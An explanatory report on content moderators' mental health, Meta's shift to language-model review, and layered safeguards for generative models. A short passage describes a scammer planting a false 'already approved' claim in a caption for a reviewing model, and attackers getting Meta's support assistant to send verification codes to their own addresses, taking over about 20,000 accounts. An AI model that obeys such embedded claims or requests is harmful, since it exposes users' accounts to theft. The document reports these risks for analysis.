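- Secondary trauma is a similar set of symptoms in someone exposed to other people's suffering. Some researchers use "vicarious trauma" if the person's view of herself and the world also changes.
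- Burnout is exhaustion and hopelessness after long periods of demanding work. It can happen in jobs with no disturbing material at all.
- Moral injury is lasting distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something one believes is wrong. A moderator might suffer it after leaving up a post she considers hateful because the rules allow it.

The standard American diagnostic manual has recognised since 2013 that people can develop PTSD from images, but only if they view them for work. A moderator who repeatedly reviews videos of beheadings can therefore meet this part of the definition, unlike a user who comes across them.

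*The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research and found no scientific study of how common PTSD was among moderators. It relied partly on journalists' interviews and on studies of other jobs, and warned that moderators who talk to journalists may have more symptoms than their colleagues. Two of its five authors worked for the vendor TaskUs. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) still found only a few studies and little agreement on what they should measure.

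Researchers have since measured PTSD symptoms, secondary trauma and burnout in moderators. None of the surveys described below measured moral injury, although Roberts had already met a moderator who was distressed at having to apply a rule on blackface she thought was wrong.

### What the surveys found

*The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) is a qualitative study in which moderators who had seen child sexual abuse material described anger, anxiety and intrusive thoughts about it. Spence's group then ran an anonymous online survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, to find out how common distress was. They advertised it through professional networks and social media. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) repeated much of the survey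 at a single company that moderates for the entertainment industry.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) asked more specific questions about PTSD and depression. It surveyed moderators in countries including India and the Philippines, and separately compared a small group of American moderators with people who labelled data or provided technical support. Microsoft paid for the research but had no part in the design or analysis. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which TaskUs researchers followed moderators at the company through a training programme.

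| Study | Moderators | Comparison group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 188 volunteers, of whom 167 finished the survey | None | CORE-10, a ten-question distress scale | 34.6% had moderate to severe distress |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 at one company | None | CORE-10 | 24.4% had moderate to severe distress |
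| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166 | None | Questionnaires | 25.9% above the PTSD cut-off, 48.5% above the depression cut-off |
| Gauthier and colleagues, US | 19 | 26 labellers and support workers | Questionnaires | PTSD: 26.3% against 15.4%; depression: 42.1% against 30.8% |
| Gauthier and colleagues, US | The same 19 | The same 26 | Clinical interviews | Current PTSD: 1 moderator against none |
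| Savio and colleagues | 311 at TaskUs, 131 by the last survey | None | ProQOL, a scale for people in helping professions | Average secondary trauma stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50 |

People who felt harmed by the job may have been more likely to answer the anonymous survey, and the researchers couldn't check that everyone who answered was a moderator. The company survey largely avoids both problems because four in five of the company's moderators took part. It found a lower rate of distress, but this doesn't prove that the anonymous survey's rate is too high, because many of the company's moderators had a milder job than someone reviewing graphic violence all day. About 44% of them saw material they found distressing less than once a month or never.

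Even so, their average distress score was 10.7 out of 40. Spence and DeMarco compare this with an average of 4.7 in an earlier study of the general population. They also cite a study in which 17.2% of students had moderate to severe distress. Young adults in demanding surroundings often score high on such scales, so students may be a fairer comparison for moderators than the general population.

### Why questionnaires and interviews disagree

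Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one of them. A questionnaire can count poor sleep or low mood from any cause, while an interviewer asks what the symptoms relate to and whether they meet the full definition of PTSD. The questionnaire figures are therefore a better guide to the share of moderators who need a proper assessment than to the share who have PTSD.

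A sample of 19 is also too small to establish the true rate, because one case in 19 is statistically compatible with anything from almost zero to about 26%.

Gauthier and colleagues also report that 43 international moderators probably had PTSD. These 43 were 47.8% of the 90 who had experienced a qualifying trauma, and 25.9% of the whole sample.

The interviews found more severe PTSD symptoms among moderators than in the comparison group, but both averages were low, at about 5 and 0.04 out of 80. The method may also have widened the gap, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and they seem to have identified such a trauma in only one of the 26 comparison workers.

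The results for depression are more worrying. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the comparison workers. Gauthier and colleagues describe the risk as eight times higher, but this figure is less precise than it sounds because a ratio can't be calculated from zero without a statistical adjustment. Eleven of the 19 moderators had had major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 others. Nobody assessed the moderators when they started the job, so some may have had depression before then. Three months later, the groups no longer differed clearly on depression. The comparison workers, however, were more likely to drink at hazardous levels.

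### Diagnoses and settlements as evidence

In Kenya, 144 former Facebook moderators have PTSD diagnoses that form part of a legal case against Meta. A clinical diagnosis is stronger evidence about one person than a questionnaire score. But people who join a lawsuit are not a random sample of their colleagues, so these diagnoses can't be used to estimate how common PTSD is among all moderators.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people had worked at a site, 200 of them sued, and doctors diagnosed PTSD in 144 of the 200. The rate among the claimants would be 72%. The rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 14.4%, if none of the 800 who didn't sue had PTSD, to 94.4%, if all of them did. A prevalence study would examine a random sample of the 1,000, including people who had left and people who were content with the job.

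The Kenyan diagnoses and the single American case are compatible. Most of the American moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, and they may have had better support and more freedom to leave than vendor workers in Nairobi.

*No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to American moderators who had developed PTSD on the job. A settlement is weaker evidence about health than a diagnosis. Its size depends on how many people are eligible, what a trial might cost and how much the company wants to avoid publicity. This one shows that Facebook took the claims seriously enough to pay, but not how many moderators were ill or what made them ill.

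According to Spence and DeMarco, a Spanish court found that a moderator's work had caused his or her mental health condition. Doctors at a Barcelona hospital also describe one patient with PTSD linked to moderation (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, 2024). Together with the lawsuits, these cases leave little doubt that the work can cause serious illness, but how often it does so is unknown.

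### Is it the content or the conditions?

A moderator who watches a video of a killing may have 19 seconds to judge it. She may also have timed breaks, a contract that could end next month and an agreement not to discuss the work at home. These conditions usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much harm each one does.

Distressing content itself probably contributes to the harm. In both surveys by Spence's group, moderators who saw such content every day had more distress and secondary trauma than those who rarely saw it. At the entertainment company, moderators exposed daily scored about 4.5 points higher on distress than those exposed weekly or monthly, who differed by only about 0.2 points from those exposed less often. Causation could also run the other way, since moderators who are already struggling may find more of their queue distressing.

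Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours of exposure to distressing content and either PTSD or depression. Most of the moderators they surveyed spent about four hours a day or less on it, perhaps because their employers had set limits. The survey therefore may not be good evidence about the effects of longer exposure.

Working conditions matter too. In the anonymous survey, moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues about difficult material and if they got feedback on how their work helped users, but more distressed if they felt bad about taking breaks. When the researchers added these three factors to their model, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant.

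The survey's result may understate the harm from disturbing content because it adjusts for withdrawal from colleagues and guilt about needing a break, which the content may itself cause. The survey still gives employers a reason to look at breaks and teamwork, which they can change more easily than what users upload.

These surveys' closest measure of pace is whether moderators feel bad about taking breaks. Steiger and colleagues report moderators' complaint that constant accuracy checks put as much pressure on them as a quota does. They also quote Stefania Pifer, a psychologist who advises technology companies. She argues that companies may offer yoga and a counsellor without considering the effect of not letting people get up from their desks.

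None of these studies measured the separate effects of surveillance or job insecurity. To protect participants' identities, the anonymous survey didn't ask who employed them, so it couldn't compare vendor workers with a platform's own staff.

There is slightly more evidence on silence about the job. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, but not in the smaller American one, moderators who had talked about their job with fewer people had worse PTSD and depression symptoms. Vendors' non-disclosure agreements could contribute to this, but people who feel ill may also talk less, and some moderators keep quiet to spare their families.

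Half of the 89 people at the entertainment company who had moved from customer support to moderation said their wellbeing had improved. Evidently, things other than disturbing content can also make a job bad for people. A better test of the effect of disturbing content would compare moderators of graphic violence with moderators of spam who have the same employer, targets and contract.

### Does automation spare moderators?

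Platforms often justify automation partly by saying it protects moderators from the worst material. Hash matching keeps many copies of known child abuse images away from them, but someone often has to watch a new video before the software can block its copies.

Exposure to such material remained common after platforms adopted these tools. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, which used data from 2021 to 2024, two-thirds of the international moderators had reviewed content about the physical or sexual abuse of children. At the entertainment company, 34.4% of moderators had seen child sexual abuse material.

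The earlier worked example shows why automation can lighten or worsen a moderator's day. The table assumes that she reviews 1,500 posts in a shift and that her share of the queue is typical.

| What the software does | Posts in the queue | Rule-breaking posts the whole team sees | Rule-breaking posts one moderator sees in a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags posts but removes none | 24,400 | 4,500 | 277 |
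| Also removes the clearest violations | 21,201 | 1,500 | 106 |
| Also discards half of the harmless posts | 11,350 | 1,500 | 198 |

Automatically removing clear violations helps everyone because it takes rule-breaking posts out of the queue. Automatically discarding harmless posts saves the platform money, but the team still sees the same 1,500 rule-breaking posts, in about eight shifts of work instead of 14. If the platform cuts staff to match, each remaining moderator sees nearly twice as many rule-breaking posts as before.

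Some content that breaks the rules, such as spam, is not distressing. If the software mainly removes spam and nudity, the moderators' queue could contain fewer violations but a larger share of violent ones. Ranking the queue by severity further increases the share of violent content that moderators see.

The remaining posts may also be harder to judge. Moderators have to pause, rewind and zoom in on a video to see what is happening, so they may have to watch an unclear video of an assault several times. Steiger and colleagues cite research which found that automation exposed volunteer moderators on Reddit to fewer offensive posts but made them anxious about the mistakes it might make.

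Spence and DeMarco think automated filtering does little to reduce moderators' exposure to distressing posts, since people still have to review flagged posts, but they offer no data on this. A platform could test this by measuring how many distressing posts each moderator sees, and how long they spend on them, before and after it automates more decisions. None of these studies had such measurements. Without them, a platform's claim that its software removed millions of violent videos doesn't show that any moderator's exposure fell.

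### Blurring images and rewriting insults

Employers can also make the remaining material less vivid. Meta lets moderators blur images or turn them grey. Other tools mute the sound, slow the video or hide faces, and some researchers have had people play Tetris straight after viewing, according to *AURA* (2024).

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises an early study by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan in which people who reviewed grey or blurred images reported more positive emotions and were no less accurate. In another early experiment, by Das and colleagues, reviewers could reveal parts of a blurred image as needed, which reduced their distress further. In a later study of video, blurring and greyscale again left accuracy about the same, and participants found that a cartoon effect helped with unpleasant scenes.

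More recent evidence is less favourable. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested image modification, including the kind Facebook uses. McDonough and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say the modification didn't reduce the harm in that test. People may feel better while looking at a blurred image but still have intrusive memories of it later. They may also have to remove the blur to make a decision.

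Park and colleagues tried something similar with text. Their tool, HateBuffer, hid the name of the group a comment attacked and replaced offensive phrases with milder ones. In the full version, a person could click to see the original words. Eighty participants acted as moderators for a fictional news site and judged comments drawn from a set of 100. One group saw the original comments, another saw them with the targets hidden, a third saw milder wording, and the last used the full tool.

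Participants who used any version of HateBuffer rated the comments as less hateful, but they felt no better and no less tired than those who read the original comments. Accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.80 in every group. Recall was slightly higher in the two groups that saw milder wording, so the rewriting didn't make them miss more hate speech.

In interviews, participants still said that HateBuffer gave them time to prepare for the original wording and kept them from getting used to hateful opinions. The experiment had only 80 people in four groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and a single session can't show whether the tool helps someone who reads hate speech for months. The interviews justify a longer trial, but an employer couldn't honestly promise moderators that the tool will protect them. If milder wording makes abuse seem less severe, moderators may also choose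 penalties that are too light.

### Imaginary glass and pictures of baby animals

Some guides for journalists recommend imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. McDonough and colleagues tested this with 202 online workers, who judged 32 images against rules based on Facebook's. Half of them were told to imagine the glass and were reminded three times.

Afterwards everyone read an unrelated article for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. Those who had imagined the glass pressed it 9.4 times on average, and the others 9.9 times. The statistical analysis favoured no effect over some effect by about six to one. The two groups didn't differ in anxiety or mood either. The participants weren't professional moderators and saw only a few images, but the result is a good reason not to recommend the technique.

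Pleasant pictures during breaks have had mixed results. People who labelled videos of car accidents felt better after watching landscapes or baby animals. But experienced moderators became more stressed when Cook and colleagues tried a similar idea with them. The researchers suggested that the pictures may have set off compassion fatigue, a reduced ability to care about others after long exposure to their suffering.

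### Counselling and resilience training

Many employers offer counselling, but some offer little. Steiger and colleagues cite a site in Austin, Texas, where five counsellors supported 450 moderators, or one for every 90.

At the entertainment company that Spence and DeMarco studied, about two-thirds of moderators used the wellbeing service at least occasionally. Those who did had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but no less general distress. Sixty per cent of moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it improved their mental health. A one-off survey may understate the service's benefit, because the most distressed moderators have the most reason to use it.

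Moderators' trust in a counselling service may matter as much as having one. Nearly a third of the moderators had at least some worry about confidentiality, and this group had clearly higher distress and secondary trauma than the rest. Press reports cited by Steiger and colleagues allege that some employers pressured counsellors to share what moderators had told them. A moderator who suspects this will probably not tell a counsellor that she can't face her queue. Employers could address the problem by paying for independent counsellors who don't report to them.

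Besides counselling, TaskUs screens job applicants for psychological traits and gives moderators paid time for group sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system. Savio and colleagues, all of whom work for TaskUs, surveyed moderators in their first three months, after five to ten months, and after 11 to 16 months. Average secondary trauma scores barely changed, from 21.1 to 21.2, which the researchers present as encouraging for the programme.

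The study had no comparison group without the training, so the scores might have stayed level anyway. Only 131 of the 311 moderators took the last survey, and the researchers don't know how many of the others had left the company, declined to answer or started too late. Those 131 began with an average secondary trauma score of 20.2, and the published averages imply that the other 180 began at about 21.8. The moderators in the last survey were therefore somewhat better off from the start. Their average score rose by about one point, a change too small to be statistically significant.

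The same moderators became slightly more burned out and slightly less resilient, and got slightly less satisfaction from helping others. The paper's abstract lists burnout as showing a "decline", but its figures show that burnout rose from 16.9 to 18.0 among those who answered all three surveys. Average burnout stayed in the scale's low range. This suggests that moderators can do the job for a year under fairly good conditions without getting much worse on average, but it can't establish that the training was the reason.

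Training in how to cope is another option. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who dealt with problems actively had less distress, while those who relied on denial or alcohol had more. But moderators can't remove a quota by planning, so those in better jobs may have more chances to cope actively. Gauthier and colleagues found that frequent negative thoughts, such as "I am a failure", were the strongest predictor of depression. Such thoughts are almost a symptom of depression, so this finding gives little guidance on what to change at work.

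### Rotation and limits on exposure

Moving moderators between types of content, or limiting their daily hours on the worst material, would directly reduce their exposure to it. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotation and compulsory breaks, based on research in other high-exposure jobs. Gauthier and colleagues also favour limits but didn't test them, so they call for studies that do.

A limit on each moderator's exposure spreads the disturbing material across more people without reducing the total. If a site has 1,000 hours of it to review each week, 50 people can do 20 hours each or 100 people can do ten. Sharing the work helps most if harm rises steeply at high exposure. There is a hint of this in the survey at the entertainment company, where distress was much higher among moderators with daily exposure than among everyone else. If that pattern is real, a few days a week away from graphic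 content could help more than slightly shortening each day's exposure.

Vendors could test this without denying anyone protection for long. If a vendor introduced a limit for some teams in January and for the rest in June, researchers could compare the two groups in the months between. The vendor would also have to lower the targets, or moderators would see the same number of disturbing posts in fewer hours.

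### Effects on accuracy and turnover

A distressed moderator might make more mistakes. She may look away from part of a video, guess so that she can finish it, or become so used to violence that a threat no longer seems serious. Moderators in Spence and colleagues' qualitative study described becoming desensitised. But none of the surveys compared moderators' mental health with their accuracy, although employers have records of both or could easily collect them.

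The closest evidence on whether protecting moderators improves their work comes from their own estimates. A third of those at the entertainment company said its wellbeing service made them more productive, and 9% said they took fewer days off sick. The experiments with blurred images and rewritten comments suggest that employers can soften some material without making moderators less accurate, but they don't show whether protecting moderators improves their decisions.

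Evidence on turnover is just as thin. Studies of volunteers link burnout and exposure to harmful posts with quitting, but volunteers don't lose an income when they leave. Paid moderators at the entertainment company had held the job for an average of 21 months, and the TaskUs researchers couldn't say who had left or why.

This gap also affects the estimates of harm. Spence's group found that long-serving moderators were no more distressed than newer ones, which could mean that people adapt or that those who were suffering had already quit. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that few studies yet follow moderators over time. Researchers would need to assess moderators before they start the job and stay in touch with them after they leave.

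## What happens when language models take over review

A platform can also spare moderators distressing posts by giving their job of reviewing posts to a language model. Meta began doing this on a large scale in 2026. It says its models make fewer mistakes than people, but some of its employees say the change has caused widespread mistakes.

### How a reviewing model decides

A classifier learns one rule from labelled posts, not written instructions, so when policy staff change the rule, engineers usually have to collect new labels and retrain the classifier.

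A reviewing model does receive the rule in words. For each post, software assembles a prompt, a block of text that the model reads before it answers. For the mother who quoted the slur a man had shouted at her son, the prompt might contain:

- the rule, including the exception for people who quote a slur to condemn or report it;
- her post, with whatever replies, pictures or account history the platform chooses to add;
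- a request for a decision, the clause that applies and a short reason.

The model might answer that the post should stay up because the writer is reporting someone else's insult.

| | Classifier for one rule | Moderator | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule comes from | Labelled posts | Guidelines, training and colleagues | Policy text and the model's own training |
| What comes out | A score | A decision, often without a recorded reason | A decision and a written reason |
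| After a rule change | Engineers collect labels and retrain it | Managers retrain staff | Policy staff edit the text and test it again |
| Common cause of repeated mistakes | Bad labels | Shortcuts and time pressure | Ambiguous wording, missing context or a flaw in the model |

A reviewing model can read the full enforcement guidelines for every post, whereas the moderators in Chatterjee's study had reduced theirs to short lists of dos and don'ts. It can also weigh several clues together. Meta says its software recognised a fake sporting goods shop from the combination of a genuine logo, very low prices and a suspicious web address. But a model still needs context, and it may well make the same mistake as a moderator if the platform sends it the comment "I'm going to kill you" without the swimming pool video or the laughing replies.

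Small changes in a policy's wording can change the model's decision. If policy staff shortened the exception from "condemn or report" to "condemn", the model would be more likely to remove a screenshot of an abusive message posted without comment. If every example of a permitted post in the prompt includes an explicit statement such as "this is disgusting", the model may treat that statement as a requirement. A model that followed Meta's old instruction to remove unclear generalisations would also have removed the Swedish post about violence against women.

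Two models can apply the same policy differently, so changing the model can change decisions even if the policy stays the same. The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A model's decisions also depend on its training as well as its prompt. Meta trained the models it uses for moderation partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). If a rule has changed since those decisions, the model's training may conflict with the current policy text.

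The written reason helps auditors, who can see at once whether the model interpreted the mother's words as an insult to her son. Meta had no such record when the Oversight Board asked why six moderators had misjudged posts about abortion. However, a language model can write a convincing reason for a wrong decision, and the reason may not describe what led to the decision, so an auditor still has to read the post.

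The user also writes part of what the model reads. A scammer could write in a caption that Meta has already approved the post, and the model might treat that as true. Thieves exploited Meta's AI support assistant in a similar way in 2026, though it wasn't reviewing posts. According to Hutchinson, they got into about 20,000 Instagram accounts just by asking the assistant to send verification codes to a different email address. Meta says it has fixed the problem. Hutchinson points out that it is very hard to block every harmful request because people can phrase one in almost unlimited ways.

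### Meta's plan and its pace

By May 2025, Meta had claimed that language models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas", as quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*. In March 2026, it announced a much broader change in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, saying it would introduce more advanced systems "over the next few years" and rely less on vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that the new tools were built on large language models.

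Meta said the systems would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas like scams and drug sales where offenders keep changing tactics. They would cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. People would still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the riskiest decisions. The company promised not to use a model first until it had consistently done better than the existing systems in all tests.

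Three months later, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the plan, reported that language models had replaced about half of requests for human review and that Meta wanted to go above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The switch could save billions of dollars a year, but Meta denied that cost was the motive.

Accounts of the article disagree on when Meta reached the halfway point. The Decoder says 2025, while ifeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) and Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* say "this year", meaning 2026. The later date is more likely, because Meta was still describing its advanced systems as an experiment in March.

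The 50% is a share of the requests that would otherwise have gone to people, and classifiers were already handling most removals without any such request. The reported target also concerns requests, and only for some types of content, although Hutchinson's headline says Meta plans to replace 90% of its content review staff.

### What happened to the staff

Handing half the posts to models removes less than half of the moderators' work if the models take the easy posts first. In the earlier worked example, moderators reviewed 21,201 posts at an average of ten seconds each, or 59 hours of work. Suppose the easier half take five seconds each and the harder half take 15. If a model takes over the easier half, the moderators still have 44 hours of work. If the platform then halves the team, the remaining moderators have only ten seconds for each post that needs 15.

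Meta hasn't published how many moderators it has cut. In March it didn't say how many of its thousands of contract workers it would cut, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. heise online reports that the first people affected worked for vendors whose contracts Meta did not renew. The 700 job cuts planned at Covalen in Dublin fit this pattern, although many of those workers were training AI rather than moderating posts.

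Meta also announced in spring 2026 that it would lay off about 10% of its own employees and move thousands of others into new AI departments. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a Reuters investigation into a more drastic plan, under which many teams across the company would have shrunk by 60%, with AI doing much of their daily work. That plan wasn't specific to moderation, and it doesn't show how many people actually left.

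TikTok's cuts are better documented because it reports to regulators how many moderators it has in the EU. That number is 41% lower than in early 2024 but rose slightly in the latest half-year, so the company may have finished its largest cuts in the EU, at least for now.

### What Meta's performance figures mean

Meta claims that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more actual violations. Both numbers come from its own tests. Infobae notes that nobody has independently verified them, and that the published accounts don't include how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it tested.

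Even without those details, arithmetic limits what the claim can mean. In the worked example, moderators caught 1,425 of the 1,500 rule-breaking posts in their queue. No model could find 10% more, because that would be about 1,568 posts, more than the queue contained. If Meta gave its models and moderators the same posts, the moderators must have missed at least 9% of the violations. Otherwise, the models reviewed posts that the moderators never received, so the test measured detection as well as judgement.

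In its March results, Meta says its software caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. If both had checked the same posts, the teams could have found at most half the violations. It seems more likely that the software checked more posts. The software also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, which is useful but doesn't show how well people would have judged them.

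An overall error rate can hide large differences between languages. Suppose moderators made 1,000 mistakes in a test, 900 in widely spoken languages and 100 in all others. If the models made 675 mistakes in the widely spoken languages and 195 in the others, they would make 13% fewer mistakes in total but almost twice as many in the less widely spoken languages.

Meta's checks may also make its models look more accurate than they are. Meta says that before it uses a model, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Those reviewers are probably more accurate than ordinary moderators, but they aren't always right, and the model may have learned some of their mistakes from appeals.

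Suppose that the expert reviewers, the moderators and the model each get 95% of yes-or-no decisions right. If the moderators' mistakes are independent of the experts', the two groups will disagree on 9.5% of posts, and Meta would count all of those as the moderators' mistakes. The model would appear to make 13% fewer mistakes than the moderators, despite being equally accurate, if about 17% of its mistakes fell on the same posts as the experts' mistakes, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

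It's also unclear which model the figures describe. Meta gave the same 13% and 10% to the Financial Times in June, when Ekonomichna Pravda described the tests as preliminary, and to The Guardian in November, when it called them "the latest tests". Between those two reports, or shortly before the first, Meta had told staff to replace Gemini with Muse Spark. Meta may have repeated the old results in November, or the newer tests may have given identical ones.

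The claim could still be true. Moderators who have 20 seconds per post and vague training are not hard to improve on, and a model that reads the whole post and the whole policy could plausibly do better. But giving moderators a minute per post might also reduce their mistakes by 13%, and Meta hasn't published a test of that.

### What employees told The Guardian

On 25 November 2026 The Guardian published interviews with several anonymous Meta employees. One said the change had been "really a mess" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). This employee had repeatedly tried to contact other teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them.

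The employees said that the software misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Because the software works much faster than people, each fault affected more users. They also said it had become harder to find someone who could reverse a mistake, even for users who knew somebody at the company. In June, people inside Meta had already told the Financial Times that the company was introducing the models too quickly and couldn't measure their performance well enough. Meta rejected that criticism.

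The employees described some of the remaining groups as "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré writes that some had only two-thirds or half of their former staff, but *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary by bdnews24.com, says that layoffs left some teams with half or a third. Infobae gives the same figures as bdnews24.com.

Several anonymous employees can't establish how often the models are wrong, because people who work on difficult complaints mostly see failures, and those who have lost colleagues have reason to resent the change. But they are well placed to know that teams disappeared and that complaints had nowhere to go. Their disagreement with Meta depends mainly on the error rate for each language, which neither side provided.

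Both accounts could be true. If a model makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but over 15% more decisions, total mistakes go up. And if the models make most of their mistakes in languages with few reviewers, Meta's average could improve while the employees who handle those languages see accuracy get worse.

Some employees also suggested that opaque AI systems could make it easier to disguise politically contentious decisions. Meta says the same rules apply to everyone and calls claims of political enforcement baseless. A written reason from the model wouldn't settle the dispute, because the stated reason could be a neutral rule even if the decision had another cause.

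### Repro Uncensored's count of restrictions

Coverage of The Guardian's report also cited figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship. According to Infobae, the group documented 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026, including 514 on Meta's platforms. It had counted 210 on Meta's platforms in all of 2025. bdnews24.com mistakenly compares the 210 with the 657, which includes incidents on other platforms. Infobae makes the same mistake in a subheading, although its text gives the breakdown.

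The group counted 210 incidents in 12 months and then 514 in six, which is nearly five times as many per month. But it can only count incidents that somebody reports or that it finds itself, and more people will contact it as it becomes better known. *Quarterly Report April* (2026), 7amleh's report on digital violations against Palestinian content, lists 307 cases in May and 114 in June, and similarly cautions that a decrease may reflect changes in how users report rather than fewer violations.

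Some of the accounts in these incidents may have broken a rule, and older classifiers or moderators, rather than a language model, may have restricted others. Repro Uncensored's data on appeals may be more informative. Users reportedly appealed in 296 cases, but only 98 of those had a documented response, and nobody knows how many of the responses came from a person. Some users may have received an answer without telling the group, but the low figure is consistent with the employees' complaint that users struggle to reach anyone.

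The group's 514 incidents on Meta's platforms are a tiny fraction of the company's tens of millions of wrongful removals per quarter. Researchers can use the incidents to find kinds of post that the models misjudge, but not to estimate how often this happens.

### The Oversight Board's response

The Oversight Board's four co-chairs cautiously welcomed the March plan. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues thought it could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare people some of the worst material. They also warned that AI still had trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that it might not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and offered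 to assess the systems independently.

They were also concerned that language models would decide what people may say without necessarily being designed around human rights. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026) reports on a later study by the Board, in which popular models refused to produce political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as criticism of governments regarded as more democratic. The study tested what models would write, not how they moderate, and a model that refuses to write a joke about a dictator could still correctly leave a user's joke up. But the same training may affect both tasks, so Meta should test separately for the same disparity in moderation.

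An independent comparison would need posts drawn at random, including ones that neither the software nor users had flagged. The models and the moderators would need to see the same information, and experts would need to judge each post without knowing what either had decided. The researchers could then report wrongful removals and missed violations for each language and each rule. They could also add a group of moderators who had several minutes per post, to separate the limits of human judgement from the effects of the quota.

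Pinterest already does part of this by comparing people and software against the same answers in its golden set, but it runs the comparison itself.

### Audits, labels and escalations that still need people

In 2020 Facebook told Australia's online safety regulator that its AI was still very imperfect and that people had to stay involved, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). The software is much better now, but people still have to check it, and a second model is a poor substitute for them in some of that work.

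If a second copy of the same model audits the first, it will probably repeat many of the same mistakes. A different model may have different weaknesses, but both could misunderstand the same new insult. The Oversight Board's earlier paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, calls for continually evaluating how automated systems treat the users most at risk. That evaluation requires people who know the language and who decide before they see the model's answer.

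Auditing a random sample of decisions would take far fewer people than reviewing every post. Suppose a platform audits 400 random decisions for each of ten rules in each of 80 languages, at five minutes per decision. That makes 320,000 decisions and about 26,700 hours, or roughly 16 people working full-time for a year. With 400 decisions, the platform could estimate an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points. It would notice if a model failed badly in one language, but it could not distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 8.7%, which is 13% fewer mistakes. To detect that difference, it would need about 8,000 decisions from each of the two groups being compared.

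People also need to check how much forbidden material remains. Meta is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring model and the reviewing model both miss a new coded insult, posts containing it will stay up and be missing from the published figure. Meta could catch this error by having people label part of the sample.

Human labels become scarcer as models take over review. Moderators used to produce them in their ordinary work, including labels for new slang and new scams. A platform with few moderators has to pay people specifically to label such posts. Appeals are an especially valuable source of labels because they show where users think the system is wrong. At Meta, moderators have usually decided appeals, but if models decide more of them, the company will have fewer human decisions to use in correcting its models. The Chinese platforms that Zhao and Zhang studied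 deliberately made their software strict, and it would stay that strict if no moderators corrected it.

Some escalations depend on facts that aren't in the post, such as whether it could get a woman in Saudi Arabia killed. A model can flag such a case, but a person has to contact people who know the situation and take responsibility for the decision. Meta says people will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police. It doesn't say this about ordinary appeals, although EU law requires qualified staff to supervise such appeals in Europe.

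Staff also have to change rules that give bad results. A model could have removed the famous Vietnam War photograph thousands of times, correctly citing the ban on child nudity each time. If staff still have time to read the model's recorded reasons, those reasons could help them notice sooner that news photographs keep being removed under the same rule.

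## How safeguards around generative models are layered and staffed

A chatbot writes something new for each user, so its developer can't wait for a finished post before deciding whether to remove it. Developers instead use safeguards, which are layers of training, software and staff meant to prevent or catch harmful use or output. Classifiers identify suspicious conversations, a language model examines them more slowly, and people read some of what the software flags.

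OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable broadly released model, describes most of the safeguard software. The most extensive safeguards cover biological, chemical and cyber risks. OpenAI has said more about its human reviewers in connection with violence than with these risks.

### A question about a virus

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that he works in a laboratory and asks why his experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. He could be a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a weapon, and either might ask in the same words. Specialists call knowledge that serves both purposes "dual-use".

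The model's own training is the first safeguard. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests or to answer them without giving dangerous help. The training examples include real conversations and invented ones based on threat scenarios.

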